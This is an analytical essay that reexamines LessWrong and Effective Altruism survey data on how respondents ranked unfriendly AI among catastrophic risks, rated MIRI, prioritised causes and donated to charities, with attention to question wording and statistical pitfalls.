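The deadline of 2100 also matters, and more for AI than for most of the other options, because nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses already existed while the kind of AI respondents had in mind did not. Of the 1,177 people who gave a date for the Singularity in 2014, half put it in 2090 or later and a quarter in 2150 or later. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2150 had good reason to choose another disaster, however dangerous they thought the AI would be. One 2011 respondent explained that his answer of 2350 applied only if a Singularity happened at all, which he thought less likely than not.

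### Why 90% dead is not the same as an existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that brings intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. The survey's threshold was a death toll, so a catastrophe could meet it without being existential in Bostrom's sense, or be existential without meeting it.

In 2011 there were about seven billion people, so a disaster that killed 90% of them would have left 700 million, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. If the survivors rebuilt, the event would be the worst in history but not an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the 2012 results contrasted a disaster that kills 95% of humanity, after which the rest recover and settle the galaxy, with one that kills only 5% but somehow prevents people from ever settling beyond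 Earth. The second could be far worse by Bostrom's definition, but it would not count as a catastrophe in the survey.

In 2016, one respondent said he was baffled by the votes for nuclear war, environmental collapse and political collapse. He recalled a Cold War worst case in which about 40% of humanity died, and noted that the Syrian civil war had killed about 3% of Syria's population. Another reader replied that after the bombs, a nuclear winter could ruin harvests for years and the world economy would collapse. The first respondent then conceded that a 90% death toll might be plausible for nuclear war.

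They then discussed whether civilisation could recover. The second reader feared that it might not, because earlier generations had used up the easily reached fuel and minerals. Someone else thought that coal, scrap metal and surviving books would keep at least part of humanity from falling below the technology of about 1850. If that is right, even a war that met the survey's threshold would fall short of Bostrom's definition.

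The 90% threshold probably affected the ranking. Wars and pandemics tend to leave survivors, and each further step from 90% dead to 100% is harder. People who worry about unfriendly AI usually imagine a system that outthinks everyone and leaves nobody able to recover. AI would therefore probably have ranked higher in a question about extinction than in one about a 90% death toll, though no LessWrong survey in these years asked both.

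Between 9% and 12% of respondents chose economic and political collapse each year, which suggests that some were not applying the threshold strictly. Some may have pictured a long chain of famine and war, like the reader who defended nuclear war as an answer. Others may have picked the disaster they thought about most.

### Did the results embarrass the Singularity Institute?

Soon after the 2011 results appeared, a commenter wrote that they did not look good for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He pointed out that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding posts, but only 16.5% thought unfriendly AI was the most worrisome existential risk. He suggested that the issue might be too hard for most people, that the Institute might have explained it badly, or that the respondents might be right.

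This conclusion follows only if the Sequences were meant to persuade readers that unfriendly AI was the greatest risk. One person disagreed, replying that they present AI as a serious risk without necessarily ranking it first. If so, a reader could agree with everything Yudkowsky wrote and still choose pandemics as the greatest risk.

Several people also pointed out that the survey asked about likelihood before 2100, while the argument treats the answers as a measure of worry. One said he expected neither friendly nor unfriendly AI by then, so he had no reason to choose unfriendly AI if anything else had a solid chance of killing 90% of humanity. Another thought an engineered pandemic could become possible fairly soon, while unfriendly AI depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict.

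A third assumption is that the Institute's work makes sense only if unfriendly AI is the most likely catastrophe. Its supporters replied that a friendly AI, meaning an advanced AI that shares humanity's interests, might be the best protection against all the other threats. Someone asked how AI could be powerful enough to save the world but not dangerous enough to top the list. The reply was a thought experiment in which other disasters will kill everyone in 2100 unless an AI prevents them. An unfriendly AI would kill everyone if it were built first, a friendly one would save everyone, and the friendly one is no harder to build. If nobody builds any AI, the other disasters kill everyone, so unfriendly AI is not the main threat, but building a friendly AI is still the only way to survive. The questioner agreed that he had missed this possibility.

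The example shows that the Institute's position was consistent, but not that its assumptions were true. It relies heavily on the claim that a friendly AI is no harder to build than an unfriendly one, while others in the thread described friendly AI as a very hard problem. One of them added that friendly AI would come too late to help with any danger likely to strike in the next 10 or 20 years. He thought it sensible for a few of the world's seven billion people to start on it early while others dealt with nearer dangers.

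The commenter's two percentages also describe different groups. The 16.5% who chose unfriendly AI are a share of all respondents, including those who had never opened the Sequences, so the figure can't show how heavy readers voted. About 420 people had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, and 180 respondents chose unfriendly AI. Even if all 180 were heavy readers, they would make up only 43% of that group. The commenter was therefore right that most people who knew Yudkowsky's writing well did not name unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe, although this doesn't show whether they thought the problem was important.

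The best-known difficulty with the complaint is that people would probably have criticized the Institute whatever the result. One reader observed that if 83.5% had chosen unfriendly AI, people would probably have taken it as evidence of groupthink. Another said he had expected LessWrong to exaggerate the danger, because concern about AI was part of the reason the site existed. The actual figure of 16.5% made him less confident of this, but he still thought any bias was more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. His reasoning is better than treating every possible result as a sign of the same fault. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that LessWrong readers all held one view about AI, but they don't show whether 16.5% was too many or too few.

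### Closer ties to LessWrong and the choice of AI

Another commenter on *2011 Survey Results* tested whether committed members answered differently from casual readers. He measured attachment to the site by karma, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and time in the community. These tended to rise together, so he put them on a common scale and averaged them into one score. He then compared this score with the answers of the 822 respondents who had answered at least one of the probability questions and had written percentages. He left out people who wrote decimals because he would have had to recode their answers by hand.

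People with stronger ties were more likely to choose unfriendly AI as the likeliest catastrophe. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and expected the Singularity sooner. All three results were significant at the 1% level, meaning that patterns this strong would each appear less than one time in a hundred if there were no real relationship. The analyst tested about two dozen questions, so one false positive would not be very surprising, but three related ones would be.

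When he dropped time in the community and measured commitment only by karma and reading, the relationships with AI and catastrophe remained, so long-standing members did not fully explain them. An apparent link between commitment and libertarian politics disappeared. The direction of the result is much better established than its size, because he did not publish the share of committed members who chose unfriendly AI, and for questions with several options he judged by eye which answers differed most.

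The Sequences may have persuaded people, which is the most obvious explanation. People who already worried about AI may also have read more of them, or those who found the subject silly may have drifted away. Users may also have given more karma to people who shared their views. A survey taken at a single moment cannot separate these explanations. Any of them would make the site's core more worried about AI than its casual readers, and the people in the core were probably the most visible to outsiders.

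Working with computers seems to have made much less difference. In a later discussion, someone suggested that communities exaggerate whatever they are interested in, so computer scientists would be the most likely to overrate the danger from AI. Another user checked the 2012 data. Unfriendly AI was the choice of 14.4% of respondents who worked in computing, including AI, and 13.5% of all respondents. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 23.7% and 23%. The survey covered only LessWrong readers, so it does not show what programmers in general believed.

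### What respondents thought of MIRI

The 2014 survey provides the clearest evidence that these readers treated likelihood and importance as separate questions. *2014 Survey Results* reports average ratings of 3.90 out of 5 for MIRI's mission and 3.23 for its effectiveness.

| 2014 rating | People who answered | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's mission | 1,412 | 3.90 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
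| MIRI's effectiveness | 1,336 | 3.23 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A median of 4 means that at least 706 of the 1,412 people gave MIRI's mission a 4 or a 5. Only 244 people in the same survey chose unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. Even if all 244 gave the mission a 4 or a 5, at least 462 others did too, so counting only the people who chose AI would miss most of MIRI's sympathisers.

Respondents were less sure that MIRI was effective. The effectiveness score is hard to interpret, because a 3 could mean "average" or "I have no idea", and most readers had little way to judge a small research group. People who liked the mission tended to rate the organisation as more effective, but the correlation was only 0.395, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many people evidently approved of the goal but had doubts about the charity. People could also approve without donating, and at least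 three-quarters of those who reported their donations had given no money to MIRI or CFAR.

Respondents who agreed with MIRI's mission also tended to think that someone alive today would reach the age of 1,000 (a correlation of 0.293) and that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct (0.263). They gave better odds to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them (0.223). Alexander called this cluster of beliefs an "Agrees with the Sequences" factor. It suggests that some respondents supported MIRI more out of general sympathy with Yudkowsky's outlook than because of a separate judgement about AI.

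### Which way the probability question ran

One result in 2014 seemed to contradict this. Alexander and Ozy reported a correlation of −0.174 between agreement with MIRI's mission and an item labelled "P Global Catastrophic Risk". They concluded that, "weirdly", people who agreed with the Sequences believed less in global catastrophic risk. It would be odd if supporters of a charity that tries to prevent a catastrophe thought one less likely than other people did.

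The label almost certainly misled them. The 2011 item was about the chance that humanity *would* reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, so a high number meant optimism. If later surveys kept that wording and changed only the label, the negative correlation means that MIRI's supporters were more worried, as one would expect.

Suppose a supporter rates the mission 5 and puts the probability of avoiding catastrophe at 60%, while a sceptic rates it 2 and puts that probability at 90%. The higher rating goes with the lower probability, so the correlation is negative, even though the supporter thinks catastrophe is more likely (40%, compared with the sceptic's 10%).

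The published answers strongly suggest that the direction never changed.

| Survey | How the results describe the item | Mean answer | Median answer | Mean chance of catastrophe, if the item was about survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Making it to 2100 without a catastrophe | 73.1% | 80% | 26.9% |
| 2011 | Making it to 2100 without a catastrophe | 67.6% | 80% | 32.4% |
| 2012 | "No catastrophic risk" | 71.1% | 80% | 28.9% |
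| 2013 | "P(Global catastrophic risk)" | 72.9% | 80% | 27.1% |
| 2014 | "P Global Catastrophic Risk" | 72.1% | 80% | 27.9% |
| 2016 | Making it to 2100 without a catastrophe | 76.3% | 80% | 23.7% |

The median was 80% in all six surveys. If the item had switched in 2013 to the chance of catastrophe, the median estimate of that chance would have risen from 20% in 2012 to 80% in 2013 and 2014, then fallen back to 20% in 2016, a swing that nothing else in the surveys suggests.

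The way the organisers worked also provides some evidence about the wording. Before the 2013 survey, *2013 Census/Survey* invited readers to suggest minor changes to a draft that was "so far exactly the same as last year's". One reader commented on the wording of a catastrophe item, but only to say that "greater than 90% of humanity" sounded odd and should use "more". For 2016, ingres wrote out the full question, which asked about reaching 2100 *without* a catastrophe, and admitted putting little effort into the probability section. That makes it more likely that ingres copied the old wording than reversed it.

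The 2013 results seem to contain the same mistake. They describe believers in cryonics, extreme life extension and similar ideas as slightly less likely to believe in global catastrophic risk, again using the word "weirdly". If the direction of these findings is reversed, both years agree with the 2011 analysis, in which people with closer ties to LessWrong gave humanity worse odds.

One piece of evidence, however, suggests that the 2014 catastrophe item measured risk rather than survival. Alexander wrote in 2011 that people who saw a high risk of catastrophe were more likely to believe in aliens and in global warming, and that the link with aliens had puzzled him in 2009 as well. In 2014 the catastrophe item had small positive correlations with both beliefs (0.122 for aliens and 0.096 for warming). If the item measured survival, believers in aliens were more optimistic in 2014, the opposite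 of what he reported in 2011.

Either the relationships reversed or Alexander had already misread their sign in 2011. A misreading seems likelier, because it would reverse both relationships at once. The 2011 analysis of committed members slightly supports this for the question about aliens, since those members gave lower odds both of survival and of intelligent life elsewhere. To explain the pattern Alexander reported, a commenter reasonably suggested that if aliens exist but have never spread through the galaxy, something may destroy civilisations before they can, and humanity may not have faced it yet. But that pattern may never have been in the data. Anyone could check this using the responses in the public 2011 file.

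Even with the sign corrected, the 2014 result is weak evidence about AI. A correlation of −0.174 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the answers, and the question covered every kind of catastrophe, including pandemics and nuclear war. The correction matters more for quoting the average. As labelled, the 2014 figure would mean that LessWrong readers saw a 72% chance of nine-tenths of humanity dying by 2100, when their average estimate was about 28%.

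## How effective altruists ranked AI risk among causes

LessWrong respondents said which disaster they thought most likely, while EA Survey respondents said which causes deserved support. In 2014, 41% of the EA respondents said they supported work on AI risk. In 2015, at most 9.4% called it the top priority. The organisers had changed the question, so the same people could have given both sets of answers without losing interest in AI risk.

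### Ticking causes in 2014

In 2014, respondents ticked every cause they supported from a list of ten. The list included metacharity, meaning work to promote or improve effective giving, and cause prioritisation, meaning research into which problems deserve attention first. Hurford and colleagues reported how many of the 813 self-described effective altruists ticked each cause.

| Cause | People who supported it | Share of 813 |
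|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71.2% |
| Metacharity | 422 | 51.9% |
| Rationality | 411 | 50.6% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42.4% |
| Existential risk (artificial intelligence) | 332 | 40.8% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39.0% |
| Existential risk (other) | 301 | 37.0% |
| Animals | 296 | 36.4% |
| Politics | 291 | 35.8% |
| Far-future concerns besides existential risk | 233 | 28.7% |

Respondents ticked 3,527 causes in total, or about 4.3 each. A tick therefore meant something like "this is a good cause", and people could tick both poverty and AI without choosing between them. AI came fifth, but it had only 41 more supporters than politics, which came ninth. Hurford and colleagues noted that environmentalism and politics received little attention in effective altruist circles, although support for them was close to support for animals. Support for environmentalism was also close to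 support for AI, which had only 15 more supporters. If ticks measured priority, effective altruists should have given the environment about as much attention as AI.

Still, respondents were not ticking boxes at random. Their answers on animals were closely related to their diets. Among vegans, 76.3% ticked animals as a cause, compared with 49.3% of vegetarians and 8.3% of people who ate meat without trying to cut down. But about half the vegetarians left the box empty, which suggests that many people separated their private habits from the causes they would endorse.

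The 41% for AI is far above the 16% of LessWrong respondents who chose unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe in the same year, but the LessWrong question allowed only one answer. LessWrong ratings of MIRI's mission are a better comparison. At least half of those who answered rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, which makes LessWrong readers look at least as sympathetic as effective altruists, though approving of one charity's mission is not quite the same as supporting a cause.

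Readers soon treated the counts as a ranking of priorities. Within a week of the results, Gaensbauer (2015), in *What Cause(s) Do You Support?*, reprinted all ten counts as figures for the causes respondents thought "most effective to work within", and suggested using them as a rough guide to what the movement as a whole supported. Gaensbauer warned that the sample might not be representative. The larger problem is that respondents had not said which cause they thought most effective. Someone who thought AI deserved a small grant would have ticked the same box as someone who considered it the most important problem in the world.

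### How grouping changes the order

Hurford and colleagues compared their counts with a LessWrong essay, "The Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism", which divided the movement into poverty, metacharity, the far future (including AI and other existential risks) and animals. They wrote that one would expect a roughly even split based on the essay, but that poverty was "a clear leader". When they grouped the options to match the essay's areas, the order changed.

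| Focus area | Options included | People who ticked at least one | Share of 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacharity, broadly defined | Metacharity, rationality, cause prioritisation | 616 | 75.8% |
| Poverty | Poverty | 579 | 71.2% |
| The future | AI, other existential risk, other far-future concerns | 441 | 54.2% |
| Animals | Animals | 296 | 36.4% |

In the grouped table, poverty drops to second, and the future moves from the middle of the list to third place out of four, with the support of more than half the sample. Neither table is wrong, but adding options to a group can only raise its total or leave it unchanged, and the size of the rise depends on how many people ticked several of them. The three future options drew 866 ticks from 441 people, nearly two each, so their supporters overlapped heavily. Nobody proposed combining environmentalism and politics, but together they would have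 had between 317 and 608 supporters, and at the upper end of that range they would have beaten poverty.

The figure for AI is 41%. The 54% covers concern about the future in general, so quoting it for AI would overstate support. At least 109 of the 441 people in the future group, about a quarter, did not tick AI and supported some other kind of work on the long-term future.

Splitting poverty into several options could also have raised its total. A commenter on McCormick's *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (2017) pointed out that "poverty" already combines health, education and economic programmes. She argued that it was reasonable to separate AI from other long-term concerns while keeping these programmes together, but at least as reasonable to combine the long-term concerns. A faulty graph had partly misled her, and she accepted the emphasis on poverty in that year's results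 once the team corrected it. Her general point also applies to the 2014 list, which had three options for causes concerned with the future and only one for poverty.

Another commenter in the same discussion thought the lists mixed problems, such as poverty, animals and AI, with ways of solving problems, such as politics and rationality. Someone who gives to CFAR because she thinks clearer reasoning will help humanity handle advanced AI might tick rationality, AI or both, depending more on how she read the list than on what she cared about. The commenter suggested asking separately about people's aims and their preferred means. He also suspected that some people who wanted the greatest total happiness over all of history still backed present-day causes because they doubted that existential risks were likely or that anyone could reduce them. A low ranking for AI could therefore reflect either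 these doubts or indifference to the future.

### Was poverty a "clear leader"?

Commenters on the effective altruism forum criticized the claim that poverty was a clear leader as soon as the results appeared. Hurford and colleagues had supported the claim with a t-test showing that, if the causes had equal support, the chance of a gap that large would be less than one in ten thousand.

One reader replied that the test had ruled out something nobody believed, since there was no reason to expect exactly equal support for four unrelated causes. He found the raw ratios more useful and thought they showed a roughly even split. Poverty had less than twice as many supporters as animals (579 against 296), and he would not have been shocked by a tenfold difference between two of the areas. He accepted that the data showed which cause was biggest, which people might not have known beforehand.

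His criticism of the test is right. In a sample of 813, a gap of about five percentage points between two causes is usually statistically significant at the 5% level, but a cause with 52% support is not a clear leader over one with 47%. The test also assumes a random sample, which this was not. Whether the split was "roughly even" is more a matter of judgment. Poverty led the next option by 157 people, which put it comfortably first but did not make the other causes minor.

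A member of the survey team agreed that the test and the conclusion were unnecessary or misleading and promised to be more careful. He added that other readers had told him they much preferred such statements to be backed by tests.

Someone else objected that poverty could not be clearly ahead if, a few lines later, the report put a broader metacharity group above it. He compared this to a survey of religions that offers "Anglican", "Catholic", "Islamic", "Buddhist" and "Hindu" as answers, names Hinduism the most popular of the four great religions, and only then adds the Anglicans and Catholics together as Christians. He argued that once the analysts had adopted the four focus areas, they should have sorted every option into them before naming a winner. The team replied that poverty led under one interpretation, which the report later called narrow.

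The two then discussed whether rationality belongs under metacharity, as Anglicanism belongs under Christianity. The critic admitted that the fit was looser but thought it good enough. Promoting effective altruism increases the number of people trying to do good, career advice moves them to more useful jobs, and CFAR's workshops aim to make them think better, so all three increase the good that other work does.

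The rationality count was also flawed. A reader who opened the raw data found that respondents had seen the option "Improving rationality or science", but the published table had dropped the words "or science". He strongly favoured better science, including open data and laboratories that share their code, but was fairly indifferent to the kind of rationality training that CFAR offers. A member of the team called the omission "definitely a mistake" and said they would separate rationality and science next time.

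The totals don't show how many of the 411 had science in mind. But the broad metacharity group led poverty by only 37 people, so if 38 of its 616 members were included only because they supported science, poverty would return to first place. The fault doesn't affect the count for AI, but it makes rationality's place above AI in the list poor evidence of enthusiasm for LessWrong's kind of rationality.

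### Graded priorities in 2015

For 2015 the team replaced the tick boxes with a five-point scale. Respondents rated whether each cause should be effective altruists' top priority, be near the top, or receive significant resources, only some, or none.

In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 37% of the 2,352 respondents (about 870 people) rated poverty as the top priority. Cause prioritisation came second with 9.4% (about 220 people), so AI risk was the top priority for at most about 220 respondents.

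The argument about poverty is easier to settle with the new format. In 2014 poverty had 1.4 times as many supporters as the next option. In 2015 almost four times as many people put poverty first as chose the next option, so it would still lead if two or three other causes were combined. No other cause had more than 9.4%, so any three together could have at most 28.2%. The 2015 list had only two options about the long-term future, one for AI and one for everything else, and together they could have at most 18.8%. Poverty was therefore clearly the most common top priority in 2015, whether or not the claim about support in 2014 holds.

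McCormick reports that about 16% of effective altruists wanted no resources to go to AI in 2014 and 2015, falling to about 6% in 2017. The 16% can only describe 2015, because the 2014 survey used tick boxes instead of a scale and gave respondents no way to express that view. The 481 of 813 respondents who left the AI box empty in 2014 may have opposed the work, had no opinion, or thought it worthwhile but not something they personally supported. If opinion in 2014 was similar to opinion in 2015, most of them were not opponents.

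If the two percentages have the same base, more people in 2015 wanted nothing spent on AI than considered it the top priority, and at least 74% of respondents chose one of the three middle steps. So the typical effective altruist of 2015 thought AI deserved some of the movement's resources but did not put it first. It would matter a lot how many of them placed AI near the top, because someone who puts poverty first and AI a close second is very different from someone who would give AI a token amount.

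It is also unclear how much LessWrong readers differed from other respondents in the causes they favored. The 2015 analysts found no statistically significant difference between subpopulations in the cause people put first, although the groups differed in gender and in how much meat they ate. That result does not show that the groups agreed about AI. Suppose 13% of 300 people from LessWrong put AI first, against 9% of 300 people from elsewhere. The LessWrong group would be nearly one and a half times as likely to choose AI, but the gap would not be significant on the usual test. In 2014, support for existential-risk causes was somewhat higher among people who reached the survey through the LessWrong link (45.5%) than among those who came from the EA Facebook group (40.0%).

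### Ten people and two questions

Suppose ten people answer both questions on the same afternoon, and nobody changes their mind in between. Their answers could still produce a large figure for AI under the first format and a small one under the second, and both figures could be correct.

| Person | Causes ticked (2014 format) | Top priority (2015 format) | Rating of AI (2015 format) |
|---|---|---|---|
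| A | Poverty, AI | Poverty | Near the top |
| B | Poverty, AI | Poverty | Significant resources |
| C | Poverty, AI, cause prioritisation | Cause prioritisation | Near the top |
| D | AI, other existential risk | AI | Top priority |
| E | Poverty | Poverty | Some resources |
| F | Poverty, environmentalism | Poverty | No resources |
| G | Poverty, politics | Politics | No resources |
| H | Poverty, metacharity | Metacharity | Some resources |
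| I | Animals | Animals | Some resources |
| J | Rationality, cause prioritisation | Rationality | Significant resources |

Four of the ten tick AI, and one of them, D, makes it the top priority, so AI gets 40% on the first question and 10% on the second. Poverty gets 70% and 40%. The real results were similar, at 41% and at most 9.4% for AI, and 71% and 37% for poverty.

Now suppose that the second survey takes place a year later, and that three more people (E, H and I) have come to think AI is a good cause, though not the best one. Seven of the ten would now tick it. But the new survey has no boxes to tick, and its headline figure counts only people who put AI first. That figure is still 10%, because only D does. A reader comparing the two published figures would see a fall from 40% to 10%, although support rose from 40% to 70%.

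There is also no reliable way to convert one format into the other. Counting a tick as "significant resources" or better fails because B and J both give AI that rating, but only B ticked it, since J ticks only favourites. Real respondents surely differed in the same way, and nobody asked them how highly they had to rate a cause before ticking it.

The published results for other causes confirm that the format explains much of the drop. Cause prioritisation fell from 42.4% in 2014 to 9.4% in 2015, yet it was the second most popular top priority. The share choosing poverty fell by nearly half. Effective altruists are unlikely to have lost that much interest in either cause within about a year. The sample also changed, with many more respondents who had come to the movement by routes other than LessWrong.

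The later surveys kept the graded scale, so a usable series begins in 2015. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) compares average ratings from that year, when poverty clearly led, through 2024, when AI had caught up. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) offers a better comparison because it follows the same individuals. It matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017, and found that 19.6% had raised AI to the top or near the top, while 3.8% had moved it down from there. No such match exists for 2014 and 2015 that could overcome the change in the question.

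### What 80,000 Hours users worked on and paid for

80,000 Hours had asked its users a stricter question in its survey of early 2014. It asked whether they worked for, donated to or volunteered for an organisation working on any of the issues on a list, and they could choose several. Of the 165 active supporters of effective altruism, 138 chose at least one issue and 27 gave no answer. Hurford and colleagues compared the five most chosen issues with their own top five.

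| Rank | Career-advice users, early 2014 | EA Survey 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global health and poverty | Poverty |
| 2 | Promoting effective altruism | Metacharity |
| 3 | Existential risks | Rationality |
| 4 | Ending factory farming | Cause prioritisation |
| 5 | Improving decision making | AI risk |

Hurford and colleagues called the two lists "pretty similar", and the first two places match. They labelled the fifth entry in their own list "existential risks", but its count covered only AI. The career-advice survey had a single option for all existential risks, so a fair comparison would combine AI with the other existential risks in the EA Survey. Based on the published totals, between 332 and 441 people ticked at least one of these, which would place the combined cause somewhere between fifth and second. The two surveys may therefore appear to differ on existential risk only because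 the two teams divided up the options differently.

The difference over animals is harder to explain in this way. Factory farming came fourth among the career-advice users, ahead of decision making, while animals came eighth in the EA Survey, far behind rationality. This may be partly because the EA Survey's list included environmentalism, which ranked above animals, and partly because the words "or science" brought rationality extra supporters. But the career-advice question was also about what people did, and people who cared about farm animals may have been more likely to give money or time to an organisation than people who approved of better reasoning.

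80,000 Hours had aimed the survey at people who had changed their career plans, and they listed more causes than the other respondents did. Existential risk still ranked third among the causes that people said they were already helping with their work, money or time, which the EA Survey's tick boxes cannot show. The ranking has no separate figure for AI, and a person who had once sent $10 to a charity counted as much as someone who worked there full time.

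## Where the money went

Donations are a stricter test of what people cared about than the causes they ticked on a survey. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, effective altruists gave nearly nine-tenths of the money respondents reported sending to MIRI and CFAR. In the EA Surveys, however, more people gave to each of the leading poverty charities than to MIRI. The totals depend heavily on a few large gifts, while the typical respondent gave a few hundred dollars or less.

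### Donors, dollars, means and medians

Suppose nine people give a charity $100 each and a tenth gives $9,100. The mean gift is $1,000, although nobody gave close to that, and the median (middle) gift is $100. Statisticians call such figures skewed because a few very large values pull the mean far above the median.

The choice of measure matters in the 2016 LessWrong survey, in which ingres asked respondents how much they had given to each of several charities in the past year. The results list the total and mean donation for each charity, and dividing the total by the mean gives the number of donors.

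| Recipient, 2016 LessWrong survey | Donors | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 254 | $483,935 | $1,905 | $300 |
| GiveDirectly | 108 | $154,410 | $1,430 | $450 |
| MIRI | 100 | $141,793 | $1,418 | $100 |
| CFAR | 40 | $127,101 | $3,178 | $150 |
| Animal rights charities | 76 | $83,130 | $1,094 | $154 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 57 | $47,908 | $840 | $200 |

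The Against Malaria Foundation had the most donors and received the most money, but CFAR had the highest mean donation and GiveDirectly the highest median. CFAR's 40 donors gave nearly as much in total as MIRI's 100, although half of CFAR's donors gave $150 or less.

A single donor accounts for much of CFAR's total. The results give a standard deviation, which measures how widely the gifts varied, of $12,969. From this and the mean one can work out the sum of the squares of the 40 gifts:

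39 × 12,969² + 40 × 3,178² ≈ 6.96 billion

One person gave at least 43% of the $127,101 that respondents reported giving to CFAR. The squares of the individual gifts add up to 6.96 billion, and this sum can't be more than the largest gift times the total given. The largest gift was therefore at least 6.96 billion ÷ 127,101, or about $54,800.

### Who gave to MIRI and CFAR

In 2013 Alexander compared the donations of 412 effective altruists with those of 853 other respondents. He published averages, and multiplying them by the size of each group gives approximate totals.

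| 2013 LessWrong survey | Mean, effective altruists | Mean, others | Total, effective altruists | Total, others | Effective altruists' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charities | $2,503 | $523 | $1,031,236 | $446,119 | 70% |
| MIRI or CFAR | $800 | $53 | $329,600 | $45,209 | 88% |
| Other existential-risk charities | $16 | $2 | $6,592 | $1,706 | 79% |

Effective altruists were a third of these respondents but gave nearly nine-tenths of the money donated to MIRI and CFAR. They gave more to charity overall, and a larger share of their donations went to these two organisations (32%, compared with 10% for everyone else).

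The totals are slightly rough because only 1,191 people answered the question about MIRI and CFAR. Multiplying that number by the published overall mean of $307 gives about $366,000, close to the $375,000 in the table.

The finding does not depend on one rich donor. By the same method as for CFAR, the largest gift was at least $58,000. It was at most about $145,000, because the square of a larger gift would exceed the sum of the squares of all the gifts. The 853 respondents who were not effective altruists gave only $45,209 between them, so the largest donor must have been an effective altruist. Without that person, effective altruists would still have supplied between 80% and 86% of the money.

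The $800 average for gifts to MIRI or CFAR depends on a small minority of respondents. The median and the upper quartile (the amount that only a quarter of people exceed) were both zero, so at most about 300 of the 1,191 people gave anything. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical effective altruist on LessWrong gave.

The comparison also does not show that joining the movement made people more generous. One reader of the 2013 results had been unsure whether to identify as an effective altruist, and decided against it after remembering that they had given nothing that year. If others did the same, some of the difference arose because donors were more likely to call themselves effective altruists. In 2016, 666 of 1,696 respondents (39%) said that effective altruism had caused them to make donations they would not otherwise have made. This is more direct evidence of an effect,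 but it relies on people's guesses about what they would have done.

### An error in the count of people who gave nothing

Alexander's 2013 report lists 450 people who gave nothing among the 1,265 who reported their donations, but 602 among the 947 who reported both their donations and their income. These figures are incompatible because everyone in the second group also belongs to the first.

The count of 450 non-donors is almost certainly right. It makes non-donors 36% of the sample, which fits the published median gift of $50, whereas a 64% share would make the median zero. Alexander may have reversed the second count, since if 602 people gave something, the other 345 gave nothing, which is again 36%. Or he may have counted everyone whose gift rounded to 0% of income. The median income was $37,000, so a $50 gift would have been about 0.1%. The public file contains both columns, so anyone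 can check which explanation is correct.

Alexander also reported that effective altruists gave an average of 3.5% of their income, compared with 1% for others. Only 55 of the 947 people gave at least 10%, the share that Giving What We Can asks for.

### LessWrong donations in 2014 and 2016

*2014 Survey Results* reports that respondents gave a mean of $1,997 to all charities and $512 to MIRI or CFAR, or about $2.01 million and $517,000 in total. MIRI and CFAR received about a quarter of all reported giving, as in 2013. Giving to other existential-risk charities rose from about $7,000 to $61,000. The results do not separate effective altruists from other respondents.

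The average gift to MIRI or CFAR rose by $204 between the two surveys, but a few donors could have caused this. Gifts varied so much that the standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary between random samples) is about $212. The median and upper-quartile gifts to MIRI or CFAR were still zero. The median gift to all charities doubled from $50 to $100, which is better evidence that ordinary respondents gave more.

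In 2016, respondents reported $2.39 million in donations. MIRI and CFAR received about $269,000 of that, or 11%, down from a quarter in 2013 and 2014. The 2016 survey reached a wider audience, and the loss of two or three large donors could also have reduced the share, so the drop is weak evidence that LessWrong readers had lost interest in the two charities.

The 2016 median for all charities, $353, can't be compared with the earlier medians because the 2016 figures seem to leave out people who gave nothing, which makes the typical respondent look more generous. The most common answer in 2016 was $100, whereas more than a third of respondents in 2013 answered zero.

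Effective altruists again gave much more than others in 2016. Ingres published average donations for people who did and did not feel anxious about effective altruism. Combining these groups gives a mean of about $1,840 for 563 effective altruists and $421 for 923 others. The ratio is 4.4 to 1, similar to the 4.8 to 1 in 2013. But the donations in these groups add up to only $1.42 million of the $2.39 million, so the ratio is more useful than the exact amounts.

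### Which charities effective altruists chose

In the 2014 EA Survey, Hurford and colleagues counted how many effective altruists had given to each organisation in 2013.

| Recipient, 2014 EA Survey | Donors |
|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 211 |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative | 114 |
| GiveDirectly | 101 |
| MIRI | 77 |
| GiveWell (for its own costs) | 46 |
| CFAR | 45 |
| Deworm the World | 43 |
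| Vegan Outreach | 27 |
| The Humane League | 22 |
| 80,000 Hours | 21 |

GiveWell's three recommended charities took the first three places. MIRI came fourth, with fewer than half as many donors as the Against Malaria Foundation but more than any animal charity. In the same survey, 332 people ticked AI risk as a cause they supported. Even if all 77 MIRI donors were among them, at least three-quarters of the cause's supporters had not given to its best-known charity. Some of those who had not given may have been students or may have worked on the problem directly.

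The donor counts conflict with another statement in the report, which says that 213 people gave to at least one charity and 95 of these to at least two. Six gave to five or more, including two who gave to seven. The greatest number of separate donations these people could have made is

118 × 1 + 89 × 4 + 4 × 6 + 2 × 7 = 512

but the full list of charities adds up to 764. The figure of 213 is probably too low, since 461 effective altruists reported giving some money that year. The order of the charities is safer than any claim about how many people gave to more than one.

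### A few people gave most of the money

Of the 588 effective altruists who reported an amount in the 2014 EA Survey, 127 had given nothing. Donations totaled $5.23 million, with a mean of $8,906 and a median of $450. One gift of $2 million made up 38% of the total. Without it, the mean would fall to about $5,500, while the median would hardly change.

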